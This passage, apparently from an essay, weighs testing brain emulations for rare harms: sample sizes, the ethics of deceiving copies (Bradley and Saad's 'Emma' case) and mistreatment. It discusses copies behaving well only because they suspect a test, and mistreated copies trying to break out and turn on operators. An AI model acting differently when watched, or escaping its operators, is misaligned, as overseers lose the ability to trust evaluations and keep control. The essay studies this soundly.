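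The tests could also detect the low rates of harm that matter when there are many copies. If a copy makes n decisions without doing harm, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate of harm is below 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with that confidence, the testers would need 300,000 harmless decisions. If Ruth made two important decisions a week, that would take her nearly 3,000 years. If each decision took a run of one subjective hour, a single copy at 1,000 times human speed could make them all in less than two weeks.

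The result would apply only to the kinds of situation the testers had thought of, and to copies that had learned nothing since the scan. A harder problem is that every copy would have reason to suspect it was in a test, because Ruth would have agreed to the scan knowing that people test emulations. A copy might behave well for that reason, as many people would in front of an examiner. The testers could get around this only by deceiving the copy into believing it was not being tested.

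Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, object to this kind of treatment. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company makes her believe she has escaped, gives her apparent chances to copy herself or destroy her enemies, and erases her memory and adjusts her when she chooses badly. It also puts her through exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. By the time it releases her, she and her copies have gone through billions of subjective years of testing. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her, including deception, confinement, surveillance, making her suffer and destroying copies that are themselves persons. They reject self-defence as an excuse because the company knowingly created the danger. They want developers to answer these objections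 before making such minds, though they do not claim that ethical testing is impossible.

Unlike Emma, Ruth could agree to the tests before the scan, and every copy would remember agreeing, which might help. But a copy in a convincing simulated bereavement wouldn't know it was in a test, so it couldn't choose to stop, as even Milgram's participants could. The 300,000 one-hour runs would add up to 34 years of experience, much of it unpleasant if the testers designed the runs well. They could use milder situations and tell the copies the truth, but they would then learn least about the conditions in which people most often go against their values.

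Bad treatment could also create the danger the tests are meant to detect. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, though optimistic, acknowledges that a copy forced to work constantly for no reward might try to break out and take back its original's life. A copy of Ruth that learned how often its operators had staged her father's death would have a reason to turn against them that Ruth never had.
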